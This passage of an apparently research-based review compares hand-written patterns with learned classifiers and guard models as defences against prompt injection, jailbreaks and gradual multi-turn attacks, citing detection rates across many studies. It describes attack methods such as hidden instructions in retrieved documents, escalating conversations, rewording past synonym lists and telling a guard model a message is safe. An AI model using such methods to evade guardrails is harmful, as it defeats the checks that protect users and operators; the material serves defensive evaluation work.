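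Of the players who had beaten all three defences separately, only 2.9% to 6.4% also beat them combined, depending on the kind of chatbot. Some of the others may have stopped playing, so these figures probably overstate the strength of the combination.

Giving the chatbot a narrower task also made it harder to attack. The table shows the average number of levels players solved against a general assistant, a chatbot meant to discuss only wizards, and one meant only to summarise texts.

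| Model | General assistant | Wizards only | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4 | 1.73 | 1.37 | 1.28 |

The restriction helped with every model, though players could satisfy the wizard chatbot's word check just by including the word "wizard" in each message. More than half of the sessions against this check succeeded. The researchers did not measure how much usefulness the narrower chatbots lost, and all three models are now old. Extracting one password is also a special task, because players mostly tried repeatedly to succeed once, whereas an employee can calculate a colleague's salary from two averages without any failed attempts.

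### Attacks that leave no trace

Neither method would stop the employee who works out Daniel Reed's salary from two averages. The employee's questions match no suspicious phrase, so the conversation's score and the count of flags both stay at zero.

The same is true of any rule that remembers only the results of per-message checks. Suppose it calculates a conversation score

S = g(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub>)

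from the message scores. If every message in an attack scores zero, S is g(0, 0, …, 0), which is also the score of every harmless conversation of the same length in which nothing looked suspicious. The rule must block all of these conversations or none of them. Changing g doesn't help, because the information that distinguishes the attack never reached it.

Mishra and colleagues define conversational risk accumulation more broadly, as a harmful conversation in which every turn scores below the threshold of a per-turn check, but a check that uses the history could still detect the harm. This includes conversations in which every turn scores zero. A formula can add up the scores of four messages at 0.5, but if all four score zero, the guardrail has to look at something other than the scores to find evidence of harm.

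Mishra and colleagues look at three other signs: how far the conversation has moved from its original subject, how many sensitive details have come up, and whether the model has begun to refuse less often. They combine the three with fixed weights, though they partly use learned models to measure the signs. On their own test set, this combination had an AUROC of about 0.60, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They use the formula mainly to explain scores and leave detection to a trained model.

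The result was weak partly because the system tries to recognise someone piecing together information about a person by counting details such as names and places. The harmless conversations on this theme were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and could contain more recognisable names and places than the attacks, which targeted fictional people. In those cases the harmless conversations looked more suspicious than the attacks, because a count of personal details does not show whether putting them together harms anyone.

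Tests can also make a conversation rule look much better than it is. CoSafe compares gradual attacks, which all have three user messages, with direct attacks, which all have one. A rule that flagged every conversation with more than one user message would separate the two groups perfectly but be useless in practice. The same rule could not separate attacks from harmless conversations in the newer test set by Mishra and colleagues, because every conversation there has eight user messages.

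*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of rules with and without memory, using AI agents that carry out office work. It contains pairs of tasks that end in the same action, which company policy allows in one case and forbids in the other. For example, an agent may send an e-mail campaign to an outside marketing platform, unless an earlier step put internal prices into the draft. One rule-based guardrail checked only the current step, and another could also use the earlier steps.

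| Where the evidence is | Violations missed with the current step only | Violations missed with earlier steps too |
|---|---|---|
| In the action itself | 76% | 50% |
| Only in what happened earlier | 100% | 92% |

Memory helped most when some of the risk was visible in the action itself. When the violation depended entirely on earlier steps, the guardrail with access to those steps still missed 92 out of 100. The 50% figure is less certain because Cong and colleagues had only 24 cases where the risk was visible in the action itself, including some that belong to a separate group. They used a language model to judge whether a violation remained, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human reviewers.

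Rules may still be able to use such evidence, despite the remaining misses. According to Cong and colleagues, a guardrail with access to the earlier steps must still work out the facts that decide whether the next action is allowed. In the marketing example, these are whether the draft contains internal prices and whether its destination is outside the company. Once a system has recorded both facts, a simple hand-written rule can forbid the action. Cong and colleagues used fixed rules on event logs to confirm which of a real marketing agent's flagged actions would have broken policy.

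The audit expert for databases similarly records what a person has learned instead of how suspicious the questions looked. A developer can build such a rule when documents have labels and the system logs every action. In an open conversation, something must first extract the relevant facts from the text.

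## How do learned classifiers compare with rules when both read the same text?

Learned classifiers usually catch more attacks than hand-written patterns, especially when the attacks resemble the classifiers' training examples. On unfamiliar attacks, their results vary widely, and patterns sometimes do better. Several researchers have tested both on the same or nearly the same text, so the difference isn't due to how much of the conversation each one reads.

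### How a classifier learns

Suppose the developer of the staff assistant wants to block questions about colleagues' pay. The developer collects a few thousand old messages and labels each one "pay question" or "allowed", instead of listing forbidden words. A program then turns each message into features, which are numbers that describe it. In the simplest version, each word has its own feature, equal to 1 if the message contains the word and 0 otherwise.

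A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

Here x<sub>j</sub> is a feature, w<sub>j</sub> is its weight and b is a starting value. A hand-written rule with weighted phrases has the same form, but a person chooses its weights, while a classifier learns them from the labelled examples.

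In logistic regression, a common type of linear classifier, the program converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−score</sup>)

It then compares p with the label y, which is 1 for a pay question and 0 for an allowed message. One way to train the classifier is to correct each weight a little after every example:

new w<sub>j</sub> = old w<sub>j</sub> + η(y − p)x<sub>j</sub>

The small number η sets the size of the correction. Every word gains some weight if it appears in a pay question that gets a probability of only 0.25, and loses some if it appears in an allowed message that gets 0.75. After many rounds, words that occur mainly in pay questions have positive weights.

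Suppose training ends with b = −1.0 and weights of 0.6 for "much", 0.8 for "Maria", 0.5 for "month" and −1.2 for "holiday". To keep the sums short, all other words have a weight of zero.

- "How much does Maria get each month?" scores −1.0 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9, a probability of 71%.
- "How much holiday do I get each month?" scores −1.0 + 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.5 = −1.1, a probability of 25%.

With a threshold of 50%, the guardrail blocks only the first message, which contains no word such as "pay", "salary" or "earn" and need not have appeared in the training data. The classifier can flag new wording because it adds up several weak signs, none of which would justify a rule by itself. Adding up weak signs can also produce false positives. For example, "How much leave does Maria get each month?" also scores 0.9 if "leave" was too rare in the training data to gain a negative weight.

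### From letters to meaning

A classifier can use every sequence of three to five characters as a feature instead of whole words, which helps with endings and misspellings. The word "salary" contains nine such sequences, and "salaries" shares six of them, so a classifier that has learned to react to one will also react to the other. But "take-home" shares none, so the classifier would have to learn about it from other examples.

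An embedding model turns a text into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model has learned from a large amount of other text that "take-home" and "salary" occur in similar settings. A linear classifier that uses these numbers as features may therefore need only a few labelled questions about salaries to recognise one about take-home pay.

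The further training that produces a guard model can change all of the language model's weights, but a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources by leaving them unchanged and training a small addition. To each table of weights it adapts, LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables, usually multiplied by a fixed factor. If the original table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the narrow tables are each 1,000 long and 8 wide, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

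A guard model takes word order and context into account, which a word list does not. It can in principle distinguish "Tell me what Maria earns" from "Don't tell me what Maria earns". But its labels still determine what it detects, so a guard model trained on violence and hate speech may not flag a question about salaries.

### Seventy-five patterns and a linear classifier

Corll trained a linear classifier on character sequences to detect prompt injection, the first learned check in his Parapet firewall. He used 5,000 labelled examples for training and 524 others for testing, 248 attacks and 276 harmless ones. He compared the classifier with Parapet's 75 hand-written patterns and with Prompt Guard 2, a later version of Meta's small classifier.

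| Check | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 hand-written patterns | 14.1% | 99.2% |
| Linear classifier | 96.0% | 88.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) | 44.4% | 88.7% |

The linear classifier missed only 10 attacks, but it flagged 31 of the 276 harmless texts, a false positive rate of 11.2%. Prompt Guard 2 missed 138 attacks and flagged 14 harmless texts. The patterns rarely flagged harmless texts, which suits their purpose in Parapet of catching known attack templates.

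The figures for the patterns probably come from a different, larger collection, although Corll lists them with the others. A recall of 14.1% on 248 attacks means 35 attacks caught. Precision would then be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one, so the listed 99.2% is impossible for that set. The difference in recall is probably too large for this to change the ranking, but its exact size is uncertain.

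The linear classifier also had the advantage of learning from the same public collections that supplied the test, while Corll used Meta's Prompt Guard 2 without further training. But he took care to keep identical texts from appearing in both the training and test sets, after finding that an earlier version of his training data contained 18.6% of the test examples.

Corll put much of his work into choosing the examples. If most attacks in the training data are long and most harmless texts are short, a classifier can score well by measuring length. He therefore matched attacks with harmless texts of the same language and of similar topic, format and length. Classifiers trained on less carefully matched data reacted to fragments of words like "secret" and "password", which indicate a text's topic but not whether it is an attempt to take control of the model. In an earlier experiment, replacing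 all the matched examples with unmatched ones lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.837 to 0.788.

Even with matching, the classifier often mistook discussions of attacks for attacks. Corll tested it on 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quote attacks, and it flagged 51.9% of the documents. Raising the threshold reduced this to 12.3%, though a higher threshold also lets more attacks through. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Both linear classifiers and patterns have this difficulty because a quoted attack contains the same character sequences as a real one. A linear classifier can tell them apart only by the surrounding text.

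### Instructions hidden in documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an assistant finds documents and passes them to the model, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) compared six ways of detecting these instructions on the same 659 test records, each containing a user's question and a retrieved document.

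| Check | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| ProtectAI's public classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 43.7% | 45.9% |
| Small language model before tuning | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| The same small model after tuning | 99.4% | 2.6% |

Prompt-Guard-86M, an older version of Meta's classifier, caught more attacks than the patterns did, but it also flagged more than two thirds of the harmless documents. Manuals and how-to guides are full of instructions to the reader, which can resemble instructions meant for the model. Llama Guard flagged harmless documents slightly more often than attacks. Meta built it to recognise harmful content, and an instruction to forward an e-mail may not contain any. A classifier built for the wrong task or set to the wrong threshold can therefore perform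 worse than a set of patterns.

The small model has about half a billion parameters. Rai had a larger language model write and label questions and documents, then had an even larger one from another family label them again without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels matched on 95.0% of the records, and Rai used LoRA to train the small model on 3,835 of these. The small model writes a short explanation before giving its verdict.

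The tuned model read the user's question as well as the document, while the patterns and the public classifiers read only the document, so the comparison was not quite equal. Rai therefore repeated the test without the question. The tuned model still caught 98.7% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 3.8%, so the question explains very little of its lead over the patterns.

The small model probably did better because it was tuned on examples similar to the test records. The same language model wrote both sets, and some attack templates occur in both, though attached to different documents. The patterns and public classifiers were not developed on similar examples. Tuning raised the small model's recall from 11.6% to 99.4% without changing its size.

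Rai also made 120 pairs of documents in which the same sentence is harmless in one document and an attack in the other. For instance, "Delete all previous output" is ordinary advice in a disk-utility manual but suspicious in a news story. The tuned model labelled both documents correctly in 75.0% of the pairs, ProtectAI's classifier in 54.2% and the patterns in 17.5%. Random guessing on each document would get about 25% of the pairs right.

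A pattern that matches only the shared sentence gives both documents the same label, so it must get one of them wrong. ProtectAI's classifier could do better without the user's question because it also read the rest of the document. The exact percentages are less reliable, since the second labelling model's output contradicted at least one label in roughly half of the pairs.

Finally, Rai tested the checks on PoisonedRAG, a collection of documents that contain false statements instead of hidden instructions. The patterns caught none of the 300 documents. The tuned model caught 0.7%, down from 14.3% before tuning. Rai reasonably regards false statements as outside the model's task, but the drop suggests that training a model to detect one kind of attack can make it worse at detecting others.

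### Why results for patterns vary so much

The recall figures of 14.1% and 68.8% come from tests by Corll and Rai that used different patterns and different attacks. Rai's patterns raised many more false alarms. Corll's test covers four languages and includes disguised or encoded attacks, whereas some of Rai's attacks contain a familiar phrase telling the model to disregard its instructions.

A rule set's detection rate can depend heavily on the attacks used to test it. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the same set of patterns on several public collections. It caught 1 of 60 attacks (1.7%) in a collection by the company deepset and 978 of 1,000 (97.8%) in LLMail-Inject, a collection of attacks on an e-mail assistant. Most of the LLMail-Inject attacks openly tell the model to override its instructions, and the patterns were designed to match such phrases. Most of the deepset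 attacks express the same idea in other words.

Munirathinam then tested the patterns on 8,276 attacks from three further collections that had played no part in their design. The patterns caught 63.0% overall, with large differences between types of attack:

- about 99% of attempts to send out private data
- about 92% of attacks that openly override the model's instructions
- about 37% of hidden instructions that look like ordinary requests

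Overall recall therefore depends on the mix of attacks. If 90% of the attacks in a test are open overrides and the rest are subtle instructions, these patterns would catch about 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 37% = 86.5%. With the proportions reversed, the same patterns would catch 42.5%. A published recall for "regex" is of little use without a description of the attacks.

False alarm rates vary just as much. The same patterns flagged 0.9% of 339 harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks, but 31.8% of the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a test for AI agents. Those tasks often combine words for actions and administrative matters in ways that trigger the patterns.

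### One example of a new attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) examined how well a guardrail can adapt after its operator has seen a new attack. It is one of the fairest comparisons of patterns and learned classifiers because each method received the same observed attacks and generated imitations of them.

The researchers chose six known attack strategies and tested them against GPT-4o and two smaller models. Each defence first received one successful example of every strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same approach to other harmful requests. The researchers tested the defences on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions. For example, one strategy encoded the request using numbers or shifted letters, and the altered version used Morse code.

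The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the patterns. Given an attack, it proposed a regular expression, and a program tested whether the expression matched the attack without matching any of a fixed set of harmless prompts. If the expression failed, the model received an explanation and tried again, up to five times. The final guardrail contained all the successful expressions and blocked any input that matched at least one. Once in use, the expressions worked like any other static patterns.

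For the guard model, the researchers trained Llama Guard 2 with LoRA on roughly 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and imitations, plus an equal number of harmless prompts. They then adjusted its threshold so the system refused as many training prompts as before. A third defence combined embeddings with logistic regression.

With one observed example per strategy, the tuned guard model reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on altered ones. The patterns cut the success rate on familiar attacks to less than a fifteenth of its original level, but lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the guard model did. We would expect this from literal matching, since an expression that matches a string of numbers won't match a string of dots and dashes.

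The embedding-based classifier also became much less effective against altered attacks, so learning from examples was not enough to make a defence adaptable. Llama Guard 2 had an advantage because it was a large language model already trained to recognise harmful requests, whereas the embedding-based classifier used only a fixed summary of each prompt.

Adding all the imitations cut the success rate of attacks against the tuned guard model from about 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over familiar and altered attacks. It only halved the rate for the patterns and the embedding classifier. A guard model can apparently make better use of many variations on one example, while each new pattern catches only the texts that match it.

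All five methods in the study increased refusals of harmless prompts, which came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The increase was small for the guard model, but its harmless training examples also came from WildChat, so it might raise more false alarms for users who write about other things.

Only one of the six strategies, Crescendo, is a gradual attack. The language model imitated it by writing whole conversations, so the training data included more than the final request. The altered version keeps the escalation but disguises the user's messages with an encoding or with numbers in place of letters. This tests whether a defence can handle disguised text more than whether it can recognise a conversation that takes a different course. The averages of 99.6% and 93.6% cover all six strategies, so they don't measure performance on gradual attacks alone.

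The study also exposed a weakness in guard models that patterns do not share. Because a guard model is a language model, the text it judges can influence its judgement. Llama Guard 2 at first caught all the attacks that filled a prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers. The researchers got past it by adding a statement to each message that the message was safe.

Even the best of these defences needs an example of an attack before it can adapt. Peng and colleagues point out that this may be too late if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

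### Where patterns did most of the work

Hand-written rules can match some new wording if they include synonyms. Munirathinam borrowed a method that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. His detector stores 187 typical attack phrases and 15 groups of words with similar meanings. It lines up each phrase with the incoming text, adding 3 points for an identical word and 2 for a synonym, and subtracting 1 for a different or extra word.

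Suppose the staff assistant's developer stores the phrase "show me Maria's salary", which can score at most 4 × 3 = 12. The message "Tell me please Maria's pay" gets 2 for "tell", 3 for "me", −1 for "please", 3 for "Maria's" and 2 for "pay", for a total of 9, or 75% of the maximum. A detector with a 60% threshold would flag it. This method doesn't need a classifier, but someone has to put "pay" and "salary" in the same group.

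Adding this detector raised the number of attacks caught in the deepset collection from 1 to 14 out of 60, and the number of false alarms on the 339 harmless texts from 3 to 13. Anyone who reads the synonym groups can get around it. In one test, the detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none after Munirathinam rewrote all 20 using words outside the groups.

His best result for rules comes from 50 made-up business documents, none of which were used to design the detectors. Thirty of them contained a hidden instruction in the same polite tone as the surrounding text. With the learned classifier switched off, the patterns and the synonym detector caught 22 of the 30 attacks, or 73%. They caught all 18 attacks that tried to send out data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only 4 of the 12 that tried to override instructions or reveal the system prompt.

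This is good evidence that rules can catch many attacks their author was not looking at when he wrote the rules. It does not show that rules do better than a classifier, because Munirathinam did not report how the learned classifier would have done on the same documents. The margin of error is also large, at about 15 percentage points, because there were only 30 attacks.

He did run both on another 20 attacks, which he had shortened to get past a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. The learned classifier flagged all 20, and the system without it caught 14. The attacks were not designed to fool the classifier, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform against attacks that were.

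People can fit a hand-written guardrail too closely to a set of examples, just as training can overfit a classifier. The style detector, for instance, uses measurements that people chose, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters. Adding it to the patterns was enough to catch every attack on an artificial test set that Munirathinam had built with the detectors in mind, but the style detector caught none on the 30 business documents.

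### When the text is unlike the training data

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much classifiers depend on familiar material. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained logistic regression on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text.

Researchers commonly mix all their datasets, train on part of the mixture and test on the rest. Tested this way, Fomin's classifier had an AUROC of 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When he instead left out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one left out, the AUROC fell to 0.912. With activations from three other language models, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

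The effect varied greatly by dataset. Accuracy dropped from 97.9% to 96.7% on one and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. A developer cannot tell from the average alone which case a new service will resemble.

Part of the problem may be that datasets have recognisable patterns. One contains only harmless office e-mails and another contains only attempts to extract a password, so a classifier can label both correctly by learning what each dataset looks like. Fomin trained a separate classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right up to 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUROC, so he does not claim that those features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies did not close the gap either.

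Fomin also tested public classifiers without training them further. The table shows what share of each kind of text they flagged. "Hidden instructions" are attacks placed in material such as an e-mail or a web page.

| Classifier | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
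| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |

Deepset's classifier catches nearly every attack because it flags nearly every input. ProtectAI's classifier caught 8.0% of the hidden instructions in Fomin's test and 88.8% of the attacks in Rai's. Fomin gave it whole conversations as plain text, while Rai gave it only the retrieved document, which may account for some of the difference. Detection rates for learned classifiers can vary as widely between tests as those for pattern-based rules.

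Fomin did not test hand-written patterns, but three of his datasets also appear in Munirathinam's study. The two studies' results on these datasets allow a rough comparison between patterns and a classifier that was not trained on the dataset being tested.

| Dataset | Munirathinam's patterns | Fomin's classifier, trained without this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject (attacks caught) | 97.8% | 71.4% |
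| InjecAgent (attacks caught) | 85.2% | 98.9% with Llama 3.1, 0% with the smallest model |
| deepset (all texts labelled correctly) | 49.1% | 77.7% |

The two researchers used different samples and did not set their guardrails to the same false positive rate, so small differences between their results would not be meaningful. The differences are large, but they do not all favour the same method. The patterns did better on e-mails containing phrases their author had expected, and much worse on the reworded attacks in the deepset collection. The classifier handled rewording better, but its success on InjecAgent depended almost entirely on which language model supplied its features.

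## Do learned classifiers stop multi-turn attacks?

Learned classifiers stop some multi-turn attacks, but in most published tests many still succeed. Guard models that check one message or one exchange at a time often miss these attacks, and giving a classifier the whole conversation hasn't reliably solved the problem. A few newer systems do much better, though their own developers ran the tests. The safeguards of two leading commercial models also withstood a large outside test in July 2026.

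### Guard models in the 2025 survey

In their survey, Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 against two multi-turn attacks. ActorAttack splits a harmful aim into innocent-looking questions about related people and things. The researchers used 600 ActorAttack queries, all written in advance, so every guardrail faced the same ones. X-Teaming uses several language models to plan an attack, read the replies and revise the next messages, so the attack differed for each guardrail. The X-Teaming test covered 100 harmful aims.

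The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when a guard model checked the replies.

| Guard model | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | 22.3% | 96% |
| WildGuard | 14.8% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner | 10.7% | 95% |

GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, cut the number of successful ActorAttack queries from about 136 to 64. Llama Guard cut it only to about 134. None of the three guard models clearly affected X-Teaming. The slightly higher success rates with a guard model could be due to chance, because the margin of error at a 91% success rate is about six percentage points and the attack wrote new messages each time.

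The same guard models did much better against single-message attacks. LLM-Fuzzer, a program that varies jailbreak prompts written by people, succeeded 49% of the time without a guardrail, 9% with WildGuard checking replies, and 0% with WildGuard checking inputs. LLM-Fuzzer also adapts to the guardrail it faces, so adaptation alone doesn't explain X-Teaming's success. The number of turns may not fully explain it either, because the two attacks differ in other ways, including the language models that write their messages.

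Gradient Cuff was the only guardrail in the survey that substantially reduced X-Teaming's success rate, bringing it down to 64%. It measures how the protected model reacts internally to a prompt, so it has a weaker signal to detect when the model barely resists. On Vicuna, an older model with weaker safety training, X-Teaming succeeded against it 93% of the time. The three guard models performed about as poorly on Vicuna as on Llama 3, with X-Teaming succeeding 90% to 97% of the time.

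The survey also tested SmoothLLM, which it classes as rule-based because of its keyword list. The survey reports that ActorAttack succeeded 89.3% of the time against SmoothLLM, almost four times its rate with no guardrail. This rate exactly equals the share of attacks that passed SmoothLLM's check, although the two rates differ for most other attacks. The test may have counted every reply that passed the check as harmful. Whatever the reason, the figure is poor evidence that rules do worse than guard models on multi-turn attacks.

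Wang and colleagues conclude that "session-level" guardrails are highly vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, but the guard models they call session-level may receive only the last exchange. If that exchange is "And for the second person on your list?" followed by the reply "$84,000", a guard model can't determine whose pay it is. The results are good evidence against relying on a single exchange, but they don't show how the same guard models would do with the full transcript.

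The systems in this test are also old. The survey's version of Llama Guard is based on Llama 2, a 2023 model, and the protected Llama 3 model is small by current standards. Newer guard models have done somewhat better, but many attacks have still succeeded against them.

### Checking a reply together with the question

A guardrail can judge a reply more easily if it also checks the message that prompted it, even without the rest of the conversation. Suppose the staff assistant replies "$84,000". On its own, that could be the price of a printer contract or Maria Lopez's salary. Checking only the question "What does Maria Lopez earn?" doesn't show whether the assistant refused. A guardrail that checks the question and reply together can block the salary and allow a refusal.

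The clearest measured benefit of checking the reply along with the prompt is fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested WildGuard on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. It flagged more than 10% of them when it checked only the prompts, but fewer than 5% when it checked each prompt with its reply, presumably because a harmless reply often resolves doubts about a suspicious question.

Giving guardrails the model's replies as well as the user's inputs helped less against ActorAttack. Checking the reply adds little if each exchange in an attack looks innocent. With WildGuard, the attack's success rate was 15.0% when the guardrail checked only inputs and 14.8% when it also checked replies. Llama Guard did not improve, while GuardReasoner improved the most, with the success rate falling from 14.3% to 10.7%.

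Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, check inputs and replies against written safety principles. Their development included thousands of hours of red teaming, in which testers try to break a system's defences. Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, group them with guard models that judge each message in isolation. Wang and colleagues also list them as a check on whole prompts or replies, not on whole conversations. Such a classifier can be very good at recognising a dangerous answer, but it doesn't see the earlier turns that would explain an ambiguous one.

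### Compressing the conversation

The obvious remedy is to give the guard model the whole transcript. If it runs after every turn, though, it has to process the early messages again and again. Let U be the average number of tokens in a user's message and R the average number in a reply. Over n turns, the guard model then processes

(1 + 2 + … + n) × (U + R) = n(n + 1)/2 × (U + R)

tokens. With 100 tokens in each message and each reply, a conversation of 10 turns requires 11,000 tokens and one of 20 turns requires 42,000. Doubling the length of the conversation almost quadruples the work.

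In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) tried to avoid this by keeping only the user's messages and putting them into a short list. The method comes from earlier research in which attackers condensed several messages into one. Kim's three formats were a hyphenated list, a numbered list and a piece of Python code with one line per message. In the main test, the average conversation shrank from about 3,100 tokens to between 173 and 288.

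Kim trained three guard models with a memory-saving form of LoRA on 779 conversations, about half of them attacks. The test used 2,037 conversations from SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks. The table shows the average recall over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
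| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Kim's headline result is Qwen3Guard's 93.8% recall, much higher than the same model's recall on full conversations. But replacing the hyphens with numbers lowered recall by 60 percentage points, even though the user's messages were the same. A guard model that had learned to recognise harmful conversations from their content shouldn't depend so much on punctuation. Chance in training also had a large effect on the results. Nemotron's recall with hyphens was 42.6% in one run and 90.1% in another.

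The table can't show which guard model is best, because Kim reports no false positive rate for the main test, and a model that flagged every conversation would have a recall of 100%. Kim did measure false positives on a smaller collection of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. When Llama Guard received lists with hyphens, it caught 98.0% of those attacks and flagged one harmless conversation (1.1%). With the same format, it caught fewer than a quarter of the attacks in SafeDialBench, so its high recall on the smaller collection did not carry over.

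Dropping the assistant's replies also loses information. A compressed version of the conversation about accountants' pay would contain the question about "the second person on your list" but not the list, so it wouldn't identify Maria Lopez. Kim acknowledges that the method may miss signs in the replies that the model has begun to comply with a harmful request.

Kim explains that a guard model must learn from unfinished conversations to detect attacks at any stage, but trained the compressed versions only on complete ones. In live use, a guardrail that recognises an attack after the last message may be too late to prevent it.

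### Misleading the attacker's program

Many automated attacks use a second language model as a judge. After each reply, the judge scores how close the attack has come to its goal, and the attacking program uses the score to write its next message. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that tries to make those scores misleading.

They compared it with other defences on GPT-4o, using 159 harmful tasks from HarmBench and five automated multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming. The table shows the average success rate of the five attacks.

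| Defence | Text it uses | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | One message or reply | 48.1% |
| WildGuard | One message or reply | 46.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | One message or reply | 40.4% |
| Temporal Context Awareness (TCA) | Whole conversation | 54.2% |
| Neural Barrier Function (NBF) | Whole conversation | 50.2% |
| D-Judge | One reply | 8.6% |

The two systems that use the whole conversation did worse than all three guard models that don't. TCA tracks risk as it builds up from turn to turn. NBF treats a conversation as moving between safe and unsafe states, and tries to block moves towards the unsafe ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing earlier turns, because the systems use different models and training, and Gong and colleagues did not set them all to the same false positive rate. Still, access to earlier turns was not enough to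 make up for whatever other weaknesses TCA and NBF had.

D-Judge is a small language model that rewrites each reply before the user receives it. It tries to keep the meaning while making the reply look more harmful to a judge. A second model checks whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. If they don't, D-Judge tries again, up to five times.

To understand why this helps, let s<sub>i</sub> be the judge's score for the reply in turn i. The attacks in the study count a reply as progress only if

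s<sub>i</sub> > max(s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>i−1</sub>)

or, in words, if it scores higher than every earlier reply. Suppose a harmless first reply deserves a 1 out of 5, but D-Judge's wording earns it a 4. If a later reply deserves a 3 and gets a 3, the program treats it as a step backwards and abandons an approach that was working. If a harmless reply gets a 5, the program may declare success and stop. Rewriting only the first reply was enough to reduce X-Teaming's success substantially.

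Of the five attacks, X-Teaming was the hardest for D-Judge to stop. It still succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% without a defence and 58.0% with Qwen3Guard. Gong and colleagues suggest that X-Teaming is less affected than the other attacks because it turns the judge's feedback into general advice for the next message instead of acting directly on each score.

D-Judge works partly because the attack program stops too early. When Gong and colleagues let X-Teaming continue after a top score, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. The success rate also depends on which model is the judge. In a version of the attack with a four-point scale, the success rate against D-Judge was 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, 25.3% with Gemini 3 Flash and 34.8% with GPT-5.4. Merely warning the judge that someone might have rewritten the replies didn't help the attacker.

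Attackers who know about D-Judge can therefore recover some of their success, though all of these rates are less than two thirds of those without a defence. A person who reads the replies may recover more, because D-Judge preserves their meaning and a harmful answer still reaches the user in slightly different words. An employee who asks for two average salaries can calculate Daniel Reed's without using a judge. Gong and colleagues tested only automated attacks, and they say D-Judge is unlikely to work against messages that an attacker has already perfected on another model.

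Ordinary users also receive rewritten replies. With D-Judge, the average score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, fell from 8.99 to 8.34. This may overstate the loss of quality, because a language model does the scoring and D-Judge is designed to mislead such judges. D-Judge made almost no difference on a test of whether replies follow precise instructions, which is scored without a language model.

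### Four checks by one overseer

Guida and colleagues take a more direct approach. Their Cognitive Firewall uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to oversee the conversation and asks it up to four separate questions in each turn:

- What would a full answer to this request allow someone to do?
- Is the user claiming a role or permission to get a restricted answer?
- Is the conversation gradually moving towards something harmful?
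- Does the reply itself contain something harmful?

The first three checks run before the protected model answers, and the fourth runs on its reply. Any one of them can block the turn. Guida and colleagues chose this rule because a combined score can hide one strong warning among several weak ones, as averaging does with pattern scores.

They tested the system on a Mistral model, using 50 conversations from ActorAttack and 50 from the human testers who had broken the modified Llama 3 models in 2024. The table's last column shows how many of 120 harmless single messages the system refused.

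| Defence | ActorAttack succeeded | Human attacks succeeded | Harmless messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 74% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 36% | 38% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 22% | 44% | 18% |
| Granite Guardian | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| THRD-style score | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| TCA-style score | 24% | 50% | 14% |
| Cognitive Firewall | 2% | 14% | 8% |

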